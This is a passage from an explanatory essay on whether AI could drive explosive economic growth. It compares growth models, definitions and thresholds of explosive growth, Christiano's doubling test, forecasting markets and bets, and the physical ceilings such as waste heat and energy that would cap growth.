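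Roodman adds that steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration, which is a form of the knife-edge objection. Charles Jones answered that objection with population growth, but US population growth has fallen from 2.9% to 0.7% a year since the 1820s while income per person kept growing as before. Roodman therefore thinks the last two centuries may be a temporary pause in acceleration. Output data alone cannot rule that out, but under Roodman's law a pause is much less likely to last through several doublings than through half a doubling.

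Some economists doubt that modern growth is exponential. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labor and capital combined, rises by about the same amount each year, so its growth rate slowly falls. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) extends this to the distant past and finds linear growth with rare breaks, around 1650, 1830 and 1930, after which the yearly increase was larger. This resembles Hanson's series of jumps, but growth between the jumps is linear instead of exponential.

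Exponential and additive growth are hard to tell apart over a working lifetime. If productivity starts out growing by 1% a year, after fifty years it is 65% higher under exponential growth and 50% higher under additive growth. The difference matters more for a forecast of a century, and more still for any theory in which a modern economy naturally grows at a constant percentage rate.

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

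In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus instead looked for early signs of a singularity in recent data. He uses "singularity" to mean a sharp and continuing acceleration once computing and AI cross some boundary, which is closer to a Type I explosion than to Type II.

In his model, the outcome depends on how easily information can replace ordinary inputs such as labor and buildings. Suppose information becomes 20% cheaper every year relative to everything else. If the elasticity of substitution is 1.5, firms buy so much more information that spending on it rises by 10% a year relative to other spending. Its share of total spending would grow from 5% to half in about 29 years, and growth would increasingly follow the fastest-improving part of the economy. If the elasticity is 0.5, relative spending on information falls by 10% a year, and information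 becomes a shrinking part of the economy, as in the weak-links models.

The direction in which spending shares move should therefore give warning long before growth itself speeds up. Nordhaus also looked for faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to capital. He concluded that the singularity is not near, because most of the signs were missing and the few that were present, including capital's rising share, were changing slowly.

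Data from the 2020s do not change that conclusion. World growth of 3.4% in 2025 is within the range of the past half-century, and computers' share of US GDP is still small. But these measures, which are good at detecting a gradual approach, could easily miss a sudden one. They reflect how firms have used information technology that mostly helps people do their jobs. If AI systems became able to do whole jobs, the elasticity would change, and the spending shares would start to move only afterwards.

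### What each reading predicts

If growth comes in modes, the next transition would take the economy from one constant growth rate to another, as on Path B. Wages, interest rates and government budgets would adjust sharply and then settle around the new rate. Under a hyperbola, the growth rate keeps rising, so they would have no constant rate to settle around.

However, the modes reading also allows for a far more abrupt change than a single accelerating curve does, with little warning in the growth rate beforehand. If the pattern of modes continued indefinitely, it would produce a singularity as well. Suppose that each mode lasts for eight doublings and is 144 times faster than the last, the ratio between industry and farming. The next mode, with a doubling time of sixteen days, would last about four months. The one after it would last less than a day, and the following one about nine minutes.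 Because the durations shrink by a constant factor, all the remaining modes together would take a little over four months. Roodman makes the same point in general terms. Modes rule out a singularity only if there are finitely many of them, and the record of two transitions doesn't show how many there will be.

More evidence from before 1700 could help distinguish one accelerating curve from a series of faster exponentials. Tax records, settlement sizes and radiocarbon dates from regions that developed separately might show whether the growth rate within the farming era rose with population or stayed constant between surges. Garfinkel's review suggests that this evidence will remain limited.

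Future data will help distinguish the two models, but only slowly at present growth rates. Starting from 3% growth, three doublings take 69 years at a constant rate and 41 years on a hyperbola with an exponent of 0.55. If growth ever reached 30%, three more doublings would take 6.9 years at a constant rate. On the hyperbola they would take 4.1 years, and growth would have risen to 94% by the end. Statisticians would then need only a few years of data after a jump to see whether the economy had settled into a new mode.

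## Choosing a threshold and a minimum duration

Historical data cannot show which curve the economy is on, so most people who forecast or bet on explosive growth define it by a growth rate that the economy must exceed at some point, whatever curve it follows. Their rates are annual, as are the rates below unless labeled "continuous". Path B's continuous rate of 30% is an annual rate of 35%.

### Where the 30% threshold comes from

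*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defined explosive growth as growth in gross world product above 30% a year and assessed whether it could happen by 2100. In Roodman's data, growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so 30% would be the next tenfold step. The first of these steps took more than 6,000 years and the second about 500, so a naive extrapolation puts 30% only decades away, as Davidson notes.

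Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had set a looser threshold. She used "transformative AI" to mean AI that drives GWP growth to about 20% to 30% a year, roughly ten times today's rate. The 30% figure is ten times the growth rate of world output, which is about 3%, and the 20% figure is ten times the growth rate of income per person in rich countries, which is about 2%. Both are far above the record for annual growth in world output, about 6.6% in 1964, according to *World GDP grows by an order of magnitude in 10 years?*, a question on the prediction market Manifold.

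The choice between 20% and 30% matters little for a path with a singularity but a lot for other paths. Path D takes less than two years to go from 20% growth to 30%, while Path C takes eight. An economy whose growth settled at 25% would meet Cotra's definition every year but never Davidson's.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, count growth as explosive if real GWP in some year exceeds 130% of its maximum over all previous years. They give three arguments that AI could cause such growth, each with a different growth path. In the first, AI workers contribute to research as well as production, and growth is hyperbolic. In the second, technology stays constant and the number of AI workers grows through investment. If an AI system that replaces one worker costs about $15,000 and the economy invests at least a fifth of its output, growth settles at a constant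 rate above 30%, as on Path B. In the third, rapid automation produces a surge that may be temporary. All three count as explosive under their definition.

Erdil and Besiroglu also specify that output means the figures statistical agencies would produce under conditions at least as good as those in today's rich countries, which includes counting new products and collecting data often enough. This condition becomes more important as growth speeds up. Agencies separate real growth from inflation by comparing the prices of the same goods at two dates, and they have little to compare if most goods on sale were introduced within the past year.

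### Excluding recoveries

Erdil and Besiroglu compare each year with the highest earlier year, rather than the year before, so that a quick recovery from a crash does not count. Suppose a disaster cuts GWP from 100 to 60, and GWP rebounds to 84 the next year. Output has grown by 40% in a year, but the world is still poorer than before the disaster. The rule also matters after milder slumps. Another Manifold question, *Will the world economy grow by more than 30% in a single year*, uses the same rule with a deadline of 2035. One participant there estimated that growth in 2021, after the pandemic slump, was only 2.6% when measured from the earlier peak.

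A bet from August 2026 applies the rule to the United States. The philosopher William MacAskill, together with Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person rises by at least 15% within a year before the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) compares each quarter's figure with the highest quarterly figure from at least one year earlier. The population figure includes only human beings, even if official statistics one day count AI systems.

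The threshold is lower than 30%, but a rich country cannot reach it by copying technology from richer ones. Several East Asian economies had double-digit growth while they were catching up, so a national threshold of 10% would pick up growth that has nothing to do with AI. Using GDP per person instead of total GDP makes the bet slightly harder to win. In the extreme scenario of Korinek, Jones and colleagues, GDP growth reaches 15% in 2030. With the US population growing by 0.7% a year, growth per person would be 14.2%, which is below the threshold.

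### How long fast growth has to last

None of these definitions includes a minimum duration, so a single year is enough to qualify. One year at 30% would raise GWP from $180 trillion to $234 trillion, or from about $22,000 to $28,000 per person. Nine years of growth at 3% would do the same. Ten years at 30% would multiply output 13.8-fold, to almost $300,000 per person with today's population. A little over 11 years at 30% would match a century of growth at 3%.

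In a June 2023 debate with the economist Matt Clancy, published in Asterisk, Besiroglu defined explosive growth as growth at least ten times the past century's average annual rate, sustained for at least a decade. The definition in his paper with Erdil, written later in 2023, required only one year.

Clancy converted the longer definition into years of ordinary progress. Income per person grew by about 2% a year in the twentieth century, so ten years at 20% would compress about 90 years of progress into a decade. He noted that 90 years was enough to get from covered wagons to rocket ships. The calculation divides the logarithm of the total growth factor by the logarithm of the growth factor for one ordinary year, which combines the rate and the duration in one number. The result depends on the ordinary growth rate assumed, so one year at 30% equals about nine years of growth at 3% but 13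 years at 2%.

Clancy gave explosive growth in this sense a probability of 10% to 20%, with most of that on growth rates near the lower end of the definition, and Besiroglu gave it 65%. Both assumed that AI could do most or all of the tasks people do now. Clancy proposed that they meet again once GDP per person had tripled. Tripling would take 55 years at 2% growth and six years at 20%.

Without a minimum duration, a definition can also count a one-time gain as explosive growth. Besiroglu argued that automation could multiply output tenfold or a hundredfold even if a quarter of all tasks could never be automated. Suppose the gain is tenfold and growth then stops, so the economy ends up the same size however long the gain takes. If it takes ten years, growth is 26% a year, which meets Cotra's definition but not Davidson's. If it takes eight years, growth is 33% and meets both. If it takes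 25 years, growth is under 10% and meets neither.

### When the example paths qualify

A minimum duration can also exclude a path on which output becomes infinite. On Path D, output grows by 23% in year 29 and then by 30%, 43%, 75% and 300% in the next four years. Year 34 has no figure because the singularity comes at year 33.3. Annual growth therefore reaches 30% in only four years and exceeds it in only three. Over those four years, however, output rises thirteenfold, almost as much as in a decade at 30%.

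The table gives the year in which each path first meets each criterion, assuming growth at Path A's rate before the start. The first and third rows use whole years, but a path can meet the other criteria partway through a year.

| Criterion | Path B | Path C | Path D |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annual figure of at least 30% | 1 | 24 | 30 |
| Average growth of at least 30% over five years | 4.3 | 25.7 | 31.5 |
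| Ten annual figures in a row of at least 30% | 10 | 33 | never |
| Tenfold output within ten years | 7.4 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| Doubling within four years | 2.1 | 16.3 | 29.3 |
| Doubling within one year | never | 66.8 | 32.3 |

Path C, a Type I explosion, has its first 30% year in year 24, three years before its continuous rate reaches 30%. The gradual version of Path B has its first 30% year earlier, in year 21, even though its growth rate rises towards a limit. Crossing a threshold early is therefore no evidence that growth will keep accelerating.

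A higher threshold can reverse the order in which the paths meet it. Path B meets every criterion in the table before the other paths do, except a one-year doubling, which it never reaches. Path D is the first to double in a year. The slow acceleration that Jones and Tonetti forecast, to 2.5% growth by 2075, meets none of the criteria. A path that later flattens under a ceiling could first meet all the criteria.

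### Christiano's doubling test

In February 2018 Paul Christiano proposed a test for slow "takeoff" that compares two doublings instead of setting a single rate. Takeoff is the period in which advanced AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. It is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Christiano added that an eight-year doubling would similarly come before a two-year doubling, and so on. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) quotes his wording.

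A four-year doubling requires average growth of 19% a year and a one-year doubling requires 100%. The test therefore shows whether the world would see several years of extraordinary growth before growth became faster still, but not whether there will be a singularity. On Path D, the first four-year doubling ends in year 29.3 and the first one-year doubling begins in year 31.3, so the path counts as a slow takeoff even though it reaches infinity two years after that.

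The same calculation works for any power law with a feedback exponent ε. If T is the number of years left before the singularity, output is proportional to T^(−1/ε). A doubling that takes n years ends when T is n/(2^ε − 1). The first four-year doubling therefore ends with 4/(2^ε − 1) years left, and the first one-year doubling begins with 1/(2^ε − 1) + 1 years left. The four-year doubling ends before the one-year doubling begins whenever ε is below 2. With Roodman's estimate of 0.55, the gap is about five and a half years.

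Path B shows a weakness of the test. Its growth rate jumps tenfold overnight, yet it counts as a slow takeoff, because output doubles within four years and never within one. With intervals of ten and two and a half years, which keep Christiano's four-to-one ratio, it counts as a fast takeoff, because output doubles within two and a half years of the jump and had not doubled in the ten years before it. For a jump of this size, the result therefore depends on the intervals chosen, whereas for a power law it depends only on the exponent.

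AI Impacts applied the ratio to estimates of past world output, looking for any doubling in n years without an earlier doubling in 4n years or less. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BCE, having never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, probably without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less. Both cases date from the spread of farming and rest on very few data points. The Industrial Revolution did not meet the criterion, so by this measure it was a slow takeoff.

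The figures also include a near miss. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before that. The case does not count because output had doubled in the 1,200 years that ended in 1200. Output fell between 1100 and 1300, and small errors in the estimates for those centuries could change the result.

Steady exponential growth in AI output can also fail the test. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers an economy in which AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is AI output plus human output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output equals human output. Total output has more than doubled over the previous four years, because AI output has grown from almost nothing and human output has grown too, so the takeoff is slow. If AI output instead grows fivefold every year, the first one-year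 doubling begins when AI output is a third of human output. Total output has then risen by only about 50% over the previous four years, so the takeoff is fast.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that the stock of AI computing power multiplied by the efficiency of AI software has recently grown about tenfold a year. If each unit could replace human work, takeoff would be fast by this test. Weak links would make it slower, because AI output would then add less to total output.

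Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the test in an online exchange. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects advanced AI to destroy humanity, thinks world growth will stay near 5% a year until then, so there would be no four-year doubling. One reason he gives is that regulation keeps new technology from adding to GDP. AI that could design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would add little to output, because design is no longer what delays vaccines. Christiano expects slightly weaker AI to have transformed the economy before AI that could destroy humanity arrives. If Yudkowsky is right, no criterion based on output would give any warning.

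The forecasting site Metaculus has posted versions of the test as questions. *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022) stood at 61%, and the original version, with four-year and one-year doublings, stood at 57%. The estimate for any four-year doubling before 2050 was only 43%. Some forecasters must therefore expect the four-year doubling to come after 2050, or have answered the original question as if a one-year doubling were certain to happen eventually.

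### Averages, caps and revisions

Surveys of economists usually measure expected average growth over several years, which can hide a short explosion. From October 2025 to February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts of average annual US GDP growth over five-year periods. Even if AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects 3.5% a year in 2045 to 2049, with a typical range of 1% to 7%. One year at 30% and four at 2.5% average 7.5%, only just outside that range. A forecast of the average therefore doesn't show whether an economist expects one explosive year or five years of unusually strong growth.

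Two technical choices also limit what we can learn about explosive growth from the survey. Some experts had forecast growth well above 10%, but when Karger and colleagues combined individual forecasts into one distribution, they treated every value above 10% as 10% so that a few extreme answers would not dominate the measure of disagreement. They also asked participants to check any forecast above 30% for a typing error, though participants could leave their answers unchanged. The medians barely depend on either choice, but we can't tell from the distributions how likely the experts think 30% growth is. Karger and colleagues explain in their summary that some of the economists doubted a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, so part of the disagreement is about duration.

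Averaging growth over a longer period can hide a longer burst of fast growth. Davidson cites a survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in GDP per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100. Growth of 30% a year for nine years and 2% for the other 71 would average 4.8%. Davidson reasonably takes the answers as evidence that the experts thought explosive growth very unlikely, but they were not asked about it directly. A question about the fastest single year would have been more informative.

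In 2020 Metaculus asked how fast world real GDP would grow in the fastest year of this century, and the estimate was 11.2%. This conflicts with Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed* (2020), which lists a median date of 2055 for the first year in which world GDP exceeds 130% of its previous peak. If there is an even chance of 30% growth in some year by 2055, the median forecast for the fastest year of the century should be at least 30%. Different people answered the two questions, and neither group was large.

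The forecasts also have different deadlines. Manifold traders gave a 25% chance of a year of 30% growth before 2035. The economist Bryan Caplan has bet that there will be no such year by January 2043. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* gave him an 84% chance of winning, which leaves only a 16% chance of such a year, despite the longer period. The odds in the MacAskill and Moll bet imply a 20% chance of 15% growth in the United States by the end of 2033. These forecasts are better evidence of how unsettled opinion is than of the true probability.

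Small differences in wording can also matter. The main question on that Metaculus page is whether world GDP will grow by at least 30% in any of the 15 years after human-level AI arrives, and forecasters put the probability at 58%. The wording does not require GDP to exceed its earlier peak, so a rebound from a disaster could count.

Statistical agencies also revise their figures. If they overestimate one year's output by 1%, growth of 30% appears as 31.3%, while the ten-year average growth rate rises by only about 0.1 percentage points. Under the rules of the MacAskill and Moll bet, the fast-growth side wins as soon as an official release shows a qualifying quarter, unless the figure is between 14.5% and 15.5%, in which case the result depends on the third official estimate for that quarter. Later revisions do not reopen the bet, so the winner could differ from the one the revised figures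 would give.

The Manifold question resolves "yes" if the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund, the United Nations or any other credible institution reports growth above 30%. A false positive is more likely than with a single source, because the highest estimate decides the outcome.

### A rate, a duration, a multiple or a shrinking doubling time

A growth rate is the easiest criterion to check and gives the earliest result. But it doesn't distinguish a one-year surge from a permanent change, and the result depends heavily on the threshold. Growth of 29% a year for a decade never meets Davidson's definition, although it multiplies output almost thirteenfold.

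A minimum duration excludes brief surges and, if the criterion uses an average, makes revisions to any one figure less important. For example, Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020) has a median answer of December 2052. One explosive year would not be enough to meet its threshold, since one year at 30% and nine at 3% would average only 5.4%. The drawback is that a criterion with a minimum duration is met later. On Path D, the ten-year average reaches 30% only nine months before the singularity. Requiring every year to pass the threshold also makes the criterion fragile. Nine years at 40% with one flat year in the middle would multiply output more than twentyfold but fail a test of ten consecutive years.

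A multiple of output measures how much people gain, whether the growth comes evenly or all at once. It needs a deadline, since even at 3% a year the economy grows tenfold in 78 years. With a deadline it amounts to an average growth rate, and tenfold in ten years is the 26% a year of the earlier example. Manifold traders gave this a 10% chance of happening by 2035, compared with 25% for a single year of 30% growth. Both markets were small, but the gap suggests how much difference it makes to require lasting growth. A multiple can also miss an explosion that ends early. Five years at 50% growth followed by five at 3% would leave output only about 8.8 times as large.

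Unlike these three criteria, a shrinking doubling time depends on the form of the curve. It distinguishes Path B, whose doubling time is constant after the jump, from Paths C and D. Observing the shrinkage requires at least two complete doublings, and more if the data are noisy. Measurement errors shift the apparent date of a doubling less when growth is faster. If measured output is 1% too high, the date moves by about four months at 3% growth but by less than two weeks on Path B.

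A shrinking doubling time does not always lead to explosive growth. In Roodman's series, the doubling time of world output implied by average growth rates fell from about 39 years in 1913–1950 to 14 years in 1950–1973. An observer in 1973 could have taken this for the start of an explosion, but the doubling time then rose to about 21 years.

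## Adding a ceiling: S-curves and physical limits

Almost everyone who uses these growth models expects the real process to level off eventually. A path that approaches a ceiling has a long-run growth rate of zero, however fast it grew on the way up, so "exponential" or "explosive" can describe only part of it. The size of that part depends on how high the ceiling is, how abruptly it slows growth, and whether some other limit takes effect first.

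### Why a plain S-curve never accelerates

The Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst published the standard S-curve, the logistic, in 1838 as a model of population. It multiplies an exponential growth law by 1 − Y/K, the fraction of the room below the ceiling K that is still free:

dY/dt = kY(1 − Y/K).

To solve it, we can follow R = Y/(K − Y), the ratio of output to the room left. By the chain rule, the speed of R is K/(K − Y)² times dY/dt. Putting in the growth law leaves kR, so R simply grows exponentially at rate k. If output starts at 1, turning R back into output gives

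Y = K/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−kt)).

On a plain S-curve, output Y grows at the rate k(1 − Y/K), which falls from the start as Y rises toward the ceiling K. If k is 3%, the ceiling is 20 and output starts at 1, growth is initially 2.85%. The yearly increases in output get larger for 98 years, until output reaches 10, but by then growth has fallen to 1.5%. On an ordinary scale this looks like a takeoff, but on a logarithmic scale the curve flattens from the start. A plain S-curve therefore cannot take an economy from 3% growth to 30%.

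*Mathematics of Predicting Growth* (2015) places this curve in a family where the growth rate is a + bY, with Y the size and a and b constants. If b is negative, growth is logistic, with a ceiling where the rate reaches zero. If b is zero, growth is exponential, and if b is positive, there is a finite-time singularity. Plotting the growth rate against size instead of date makes the three cases easy to tell apart.

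### Path D under a ceiling

On that plot, Path D is a line that rises forever. Adding a ceiling bends it over:

growth rate = 0.03 × Y × (1 − Y/K).

The rate is now a parabola. It is highest when output is half the ceiling, where it equals 0.03K/4, and it falls to zero as output approaches K. Adding up the time that each increase takes, as in the test for a singularity, gives the year in which output reaches Y:

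t = [1 − 1/Y + (1/K) ln(Y(K − 1)/(K − Y))]/0.03.

| Ceiling K | Output in year 30 | Peak growth rate | Year of the peak | Time above 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.1 | 15% | 34.9 | none |
| 40 | 6.6 | 30% | 34.7 | none |
| 100 | 8.2 | 75% | 34.2 | 4.0 years |
| 1,000 | 9.8 | 750% | 33.5 | 3.6 years |
| none | 10 | no limit | none | 3.3 years |

With a ceiling of 20, growth peaks at 15% and falls back below 3% about six years later. Output becomes infinite in year 33 under the uncapped law, but this economy never grows explosively by the usual definition. A ceiling this low is plausible. The weak-links formula gives exactly 20 if machines become infinitely productive at 95% of the economy's tasks, people keep the other 5%, and the elasticity of substitution is a half.

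The ceiling must exceed 40 for the instantaneous growth rate to pass 30%. But the common 30% threshold is for annual growth, and a ceiling of just over 35 is enough for one year of 30% growth.

With a ceiling of 1,000, growth stays above 30% for 3.6 years and peaks at 750%, a rate that doubles output in 34 days. Three months after the peak, growth is below 3%. A higher ceiling raises the peak, but growth on Path D stays above 30% for at most about four years, however high the ceiling.

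The result also depends on how abruptly the ceiling slows growth. *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* multiplies the 1960 population law by 1 − (N/M)^μ to add a ceiling M. The larger μ is, the closer the population gets to the ceiling before growth slows much. The same change to Path D, with a ceiling of 20, gives a peak growth rate of 15% if μ is 1, 23% if μ is 2 and 32% if μ is 4. Two forecasters could agree on the feedback and the ceiling and still disagree about whether growth will ever reach 30%.

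In the post, several choices of the constants fit the population record reasonably well. Setting μ to 1 looks wrong, however, because it puts the ceiling at about twice the population at which growth peaked. Growth peaked in the 1960s, when there were fewer than 4 billion people, so the ceiling would be below 8 billion, which the world has already passed.

### Limits on the growth rate

A ceiling limits the level of output. Ord distinguishes it from limits on how fast output can rise each year, in either absolute or percentage terms.

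Suppose a limit takes effect on Path D in year 30, when output is 10, the growth rate is 30% and the economy is adding 3 units a year. If the economy can never add more than 3 units a year, output is 40 in year 40 and 70 in year 50, by which time the growth rate has dropped to about 4%. If instead the growth rate can never exceed 30%, output is about 200 in year 40 and 4,000 in year 50. Output follows a straight line in the first case and a faster exponential in the second, so neither path has a ceiling or a singularity.

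Some limits cap the growth rate of output but not output itself. Davidson considers a maximum level of technology, set by physics, in an economy where machines do every task. If technology stopped improving after a tenfold gain, growth in the earlier example of such an economy would settle at 0.2 × 3.5 − 0.05, or 65% a year. The economy could keep growing at that rate until it reached a limit other than technology.

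The energy payback time of solar panels works in the same way. It would limit an economy that ran on them to growth of about 100% a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* adds that engineers cannot shorten this time indefinitely, because each function of a panel requires some minimum mass of material and each kilogram takes some minimum energy to produce.

Other estimates of the maximum growth rate are far higher. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that physical labor might eventually double in days or weeks, once very small machines can build arbitrary structures. That would be a growth rate of thousands of percent a year.

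### Ord's phases

Ord expects both kinds of limit to affect the growth of AI capabilities. A minimum length for each round turns the superexponential phase into a fast exponential, and a ceiling later turns that into a plateau. He notes that the growth rate rises more slowly towards the end of the superexponential phase, so a formula that fits the start of that phase will overshoot the end.

Adding a ceiling to the gradual version of Path B, whose growth rate climbs from 3% towards 30%, can illustrate these phases. With a ceiling of 1,000, growth reaches 20% in year 10, peaks at 25% in year 21 and is back below 3% by year 40. The fast exponential never appears, because the ceiling slows growth before the rate has finished rising. With a ceiling of a billion, growth stays between 29% and 30% from year 33 to year 66, so the economy is nearly exponential for those decades. The phases are therefore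 distinct only if the ceiling is very far above the starting point.

A ceiling is a firm barrier only if it stays fixed or rises more slowly than output. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* uses a version of the logistic in which the growth rate is proportional to the absolute room left, K − Y, and shows that growth can still reach infinity in finite time if K rises fast enough. Suppose new technology always keeps the ceiling at twice current output. The room left then equals output, so the growth rate is proportional to output, as in Path D. If the growth rate instead depends on the room left as a fraction of the ceiling, as in Verhulst's version, the same rising ceiling produces an ordinary exponential.

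### How many doublings are left

Physics supplies some ceilings that technology cannot raise. At a constant growth rate, the time left before reaching one is

ln(ceiling/present level)/growth rate.

The time growth takes to approach a ceiling depends on the logarithm of the ceiling, so even a large error in the ceiling matters little. A ceiling ten times higher adds 77 years at 3% growth and less than eight years at 30%.

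In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Thomas Murphy extrapolated world energy use from about 18 terawatts, assuming it grows tenfold per century. That is 2.3% a year, close to the historical trend. Energy use would exceed all the sunlight that reaches Earth in just over 400 years, the Sun's entire output in 1,300 years, and the output of every star in the Milky Way in 2,400 years. An earlier version, *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), started from 12 terawatts, which delays each date by only about 18 years.

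Waste heat would become a problem sooner. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, which Earth can only get rid of by radiating it into space, and radiating more heat requires a higher temperature. Murphy calculates that if energy use grew 2.3% a year, the surface would reach the boiling point of water in a little over 400 years. This warming would add to the greenhouse effect and would happen even without carbon dioxide emissions from energy use.

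*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) uses lower and more relevant thresholds. Warming of about 6°C might collapse global biodiversity, 12°C could make large parts of Earth uninhabitable for people, and at about 42°C the planet would start to lose its water. Human energy use now adds about 0.04 watts of heat per square meter of Earth's surface, compared with about 238 watts from absorbed sunlight. By the paper's formula, 6°C of warming requires about 20 watts per square meter of added heat, roughly 510 times today's human contribution.

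Solar power adds less heat, since much of the sunlight that panels absorb would have warmed the ground anyway. Under the most favorable assumptions, the extra heat is 30% of the energy used. That allows fewer than two more doublings of energy use.

Holden Karnofsky illustrates the limit set by matter in *This Can't Go On*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. If the economy grew 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's.

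The table converts these ceilings into doublings. It assumes that energy use rises in proportion to output.

| Ceiling | Multiple of today's level | Doublings left | Years at 3% | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms Earth by 6°C | 510 | 9 | 210 | 21 |
| Waste heat warms Earth by 12°C | 1,050 | 10 | 230 | 23 |
| Waste heat warms Earth by 42°C | 4,300 | 12 | 280 | 28 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 10^4 | 13 | 310 | 31 |
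| The Sun's whole output | 10^13 | 43 | 1,000 | 100 |
| All the stars in the Milky Way | 10^24 | 80 | 1,800 | 180 |
| One of today's economies per atom in the galaxy | 10^70 | 233 | 5,400 | 540 |

Even a very high ceiling leaves little time for fast growth. Karnofsky calculates that an economy that doubled every year would reach the limit set by the number of atoms within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach it within about 20 years.

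Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, as Murphy points out, so an economy growing at either rate could not reach the last two rows of the table. Ord observes that growth beyond the solar system would be slow and cubic. If a civilization spread outward at a constant speed, the volume within its reach would grow with the cube of time, so its growth rate after t years would be 3/t. That is 3% a year after a century and 0.3% after a thousand years. Growth at 3% or more would therefore have to end at roughly the Sun's output, about 43 doublings from now.

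Path D would run into the lowest of these ceilings almost on schedule. With a ceiling of 510, its growth peaks at about 380% in year 34. With the Sun's energy output as the ceiling, the formula has output doubling every 0.3 milliseconds at the peak. Light from the Sun takes eight minutes to reach Earth, so some limit on the growth rate would have to take effect long before growth became that fast.

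The label for a growth path depends on which limit it reaches first. If energy payback limits growth to 100% a year, Path D reaches that rate when output is 33, then grows exponentially for less than three years before the waste heat warms Earth by 6°C. If the economy could double every week, waste heat would stop growth before it reached that rate, and the path would have no fast exponential phase.

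Ceilings on computation are harder to estimate. Ord lists several that AI might reach, at different heights. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm, and a lack of training data may stop progress earlier still. This uncertainty matters less than it seems because AI is growing so fast. Computing power and software efficiency together have recently grown about tenfold a year, and at that pace AI would reach even a ceiling a billion times above today's level in nine years.

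### Whether output has to use energy

The economy might be able to grow without using more energy. According to Murphy, energy use per dollar of output falls by about 1% a year, so world output can grow by 3% a year while energy use grows by 2%. He doubts that efficiency can keep improving at this rate for long, because electric motors are already 80% to 90% efficient and LED lamps are only a factor of three below the theoretical limit for white light. He expects most uses of energy to improve by much less than a factor of ten. A factor of ten would add 3.3 doublings to the table, or 77 years at 3% growth and eight at 30%.

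A more fundamental reply is that people could value things that need hardly any resources. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky reports that some readers objected that creativity could keep improving the quality of life without using more and more material.

Murphy answers that essentials would become absurdly cheap. Suppose that energy, food and materials stop growing when they are half of the economy, and that total output keeps growing tenfold per century. They would be 5% of the economy after 100 years and 0.5% after 200 years, so they would cost almost nothing. He argues that a single person could then buy up the whole supply and raise the price. If activities that use few resources can never exceed 75% of the economy, output in this example can at most double after physical growth stops.

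The weak-links formula also gives a doubling if half of the economy becomes infinitely productive and the elasticity of substitution is a half. At higher elasticities the ceiling rises quickly, and at 1 or above it disappears. Murphy's argument assumes that people won't accept substitutes for physical goods, which is plausible for food but less so for most of what people in rich countries buy.

### The objection from infinite output

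Some economists think a prediction of infinite output discredits a model. Robert Solow objected in 1994 to models in which a quantity will "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". Davidson quotes Solow but finds the objection unconvincing for several reasons.

Scientists routinely use theories that work only within certain bounds. Engineers still rely on Newton's mechanics, for example, even though it fails for objects moving close to the speed of light. There is also a known reason for the feedback to stop, which is that once an economy uses its fixed resources in the best possible way, reinvesting output no longer raises future output much. That growth must stop at that point is only weak evidence that the economy is near it today. Davidson adds that some models, such as those with a Type I explosion, have no singularity at all.

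Ord makes a similar defense. He compares the singularity in a growth model to singularities in physics, which mark where a theory breaks down and some effect it omits must take over. On this view, a model with a singularity succeeds if it describes a substantial part of the path better than equally simple alternatives do. Karnofsky suggests reading a forecast of infinite growth as a forecast of the fastest growth possible before the economy reaches its limits.

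Ord also admits that ceilings are a problem for his own classification, because whether growth is singular or merely superexponential depends on what happens as the level goes to infinity, which no real process reaches. He defends it by analogy with computer science, where theorists distinguish problems that an idealized computer with unlimited memory can solve from those that a finite machine can solve. That distinction disappears if every input has a maximum size, but it is still useful for understanding real computers.

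Output can stay finite at a singularity. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* includes an equation in which only the growth rate becomes infinite. For example, suppose an economy's growth rate starts at 3% and rises in inverse proportion to the square root of the time left before year 33.3. The growth rate becomes infinite in that year, but output is only 7.4 times its starting level.

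These replies show that predicting an impossible infinity is no reason to reject a model, but not that the model will hold long enough to produce explosive growth. That depends on the ceiling, which the uncapped model leaves out. With a logistic ceiling, Path D produces explosive growth only if the economy can grow to more than about 35 times its current size.

Anyone who thinks the ceiling is below 35 times the economy's present size has to accept that ordinary growth will end too. At 3% a year, the economy would reach that size in about 120 years, and growth would slow well before then, within the lifetimes of people now alive. The physical ceilings in the table are all at least ten times higher. Skeptics therefore have a stronger case if they argue for a limit on the growth rate, which could rule out 30% growth and still allow 3% for centuries.

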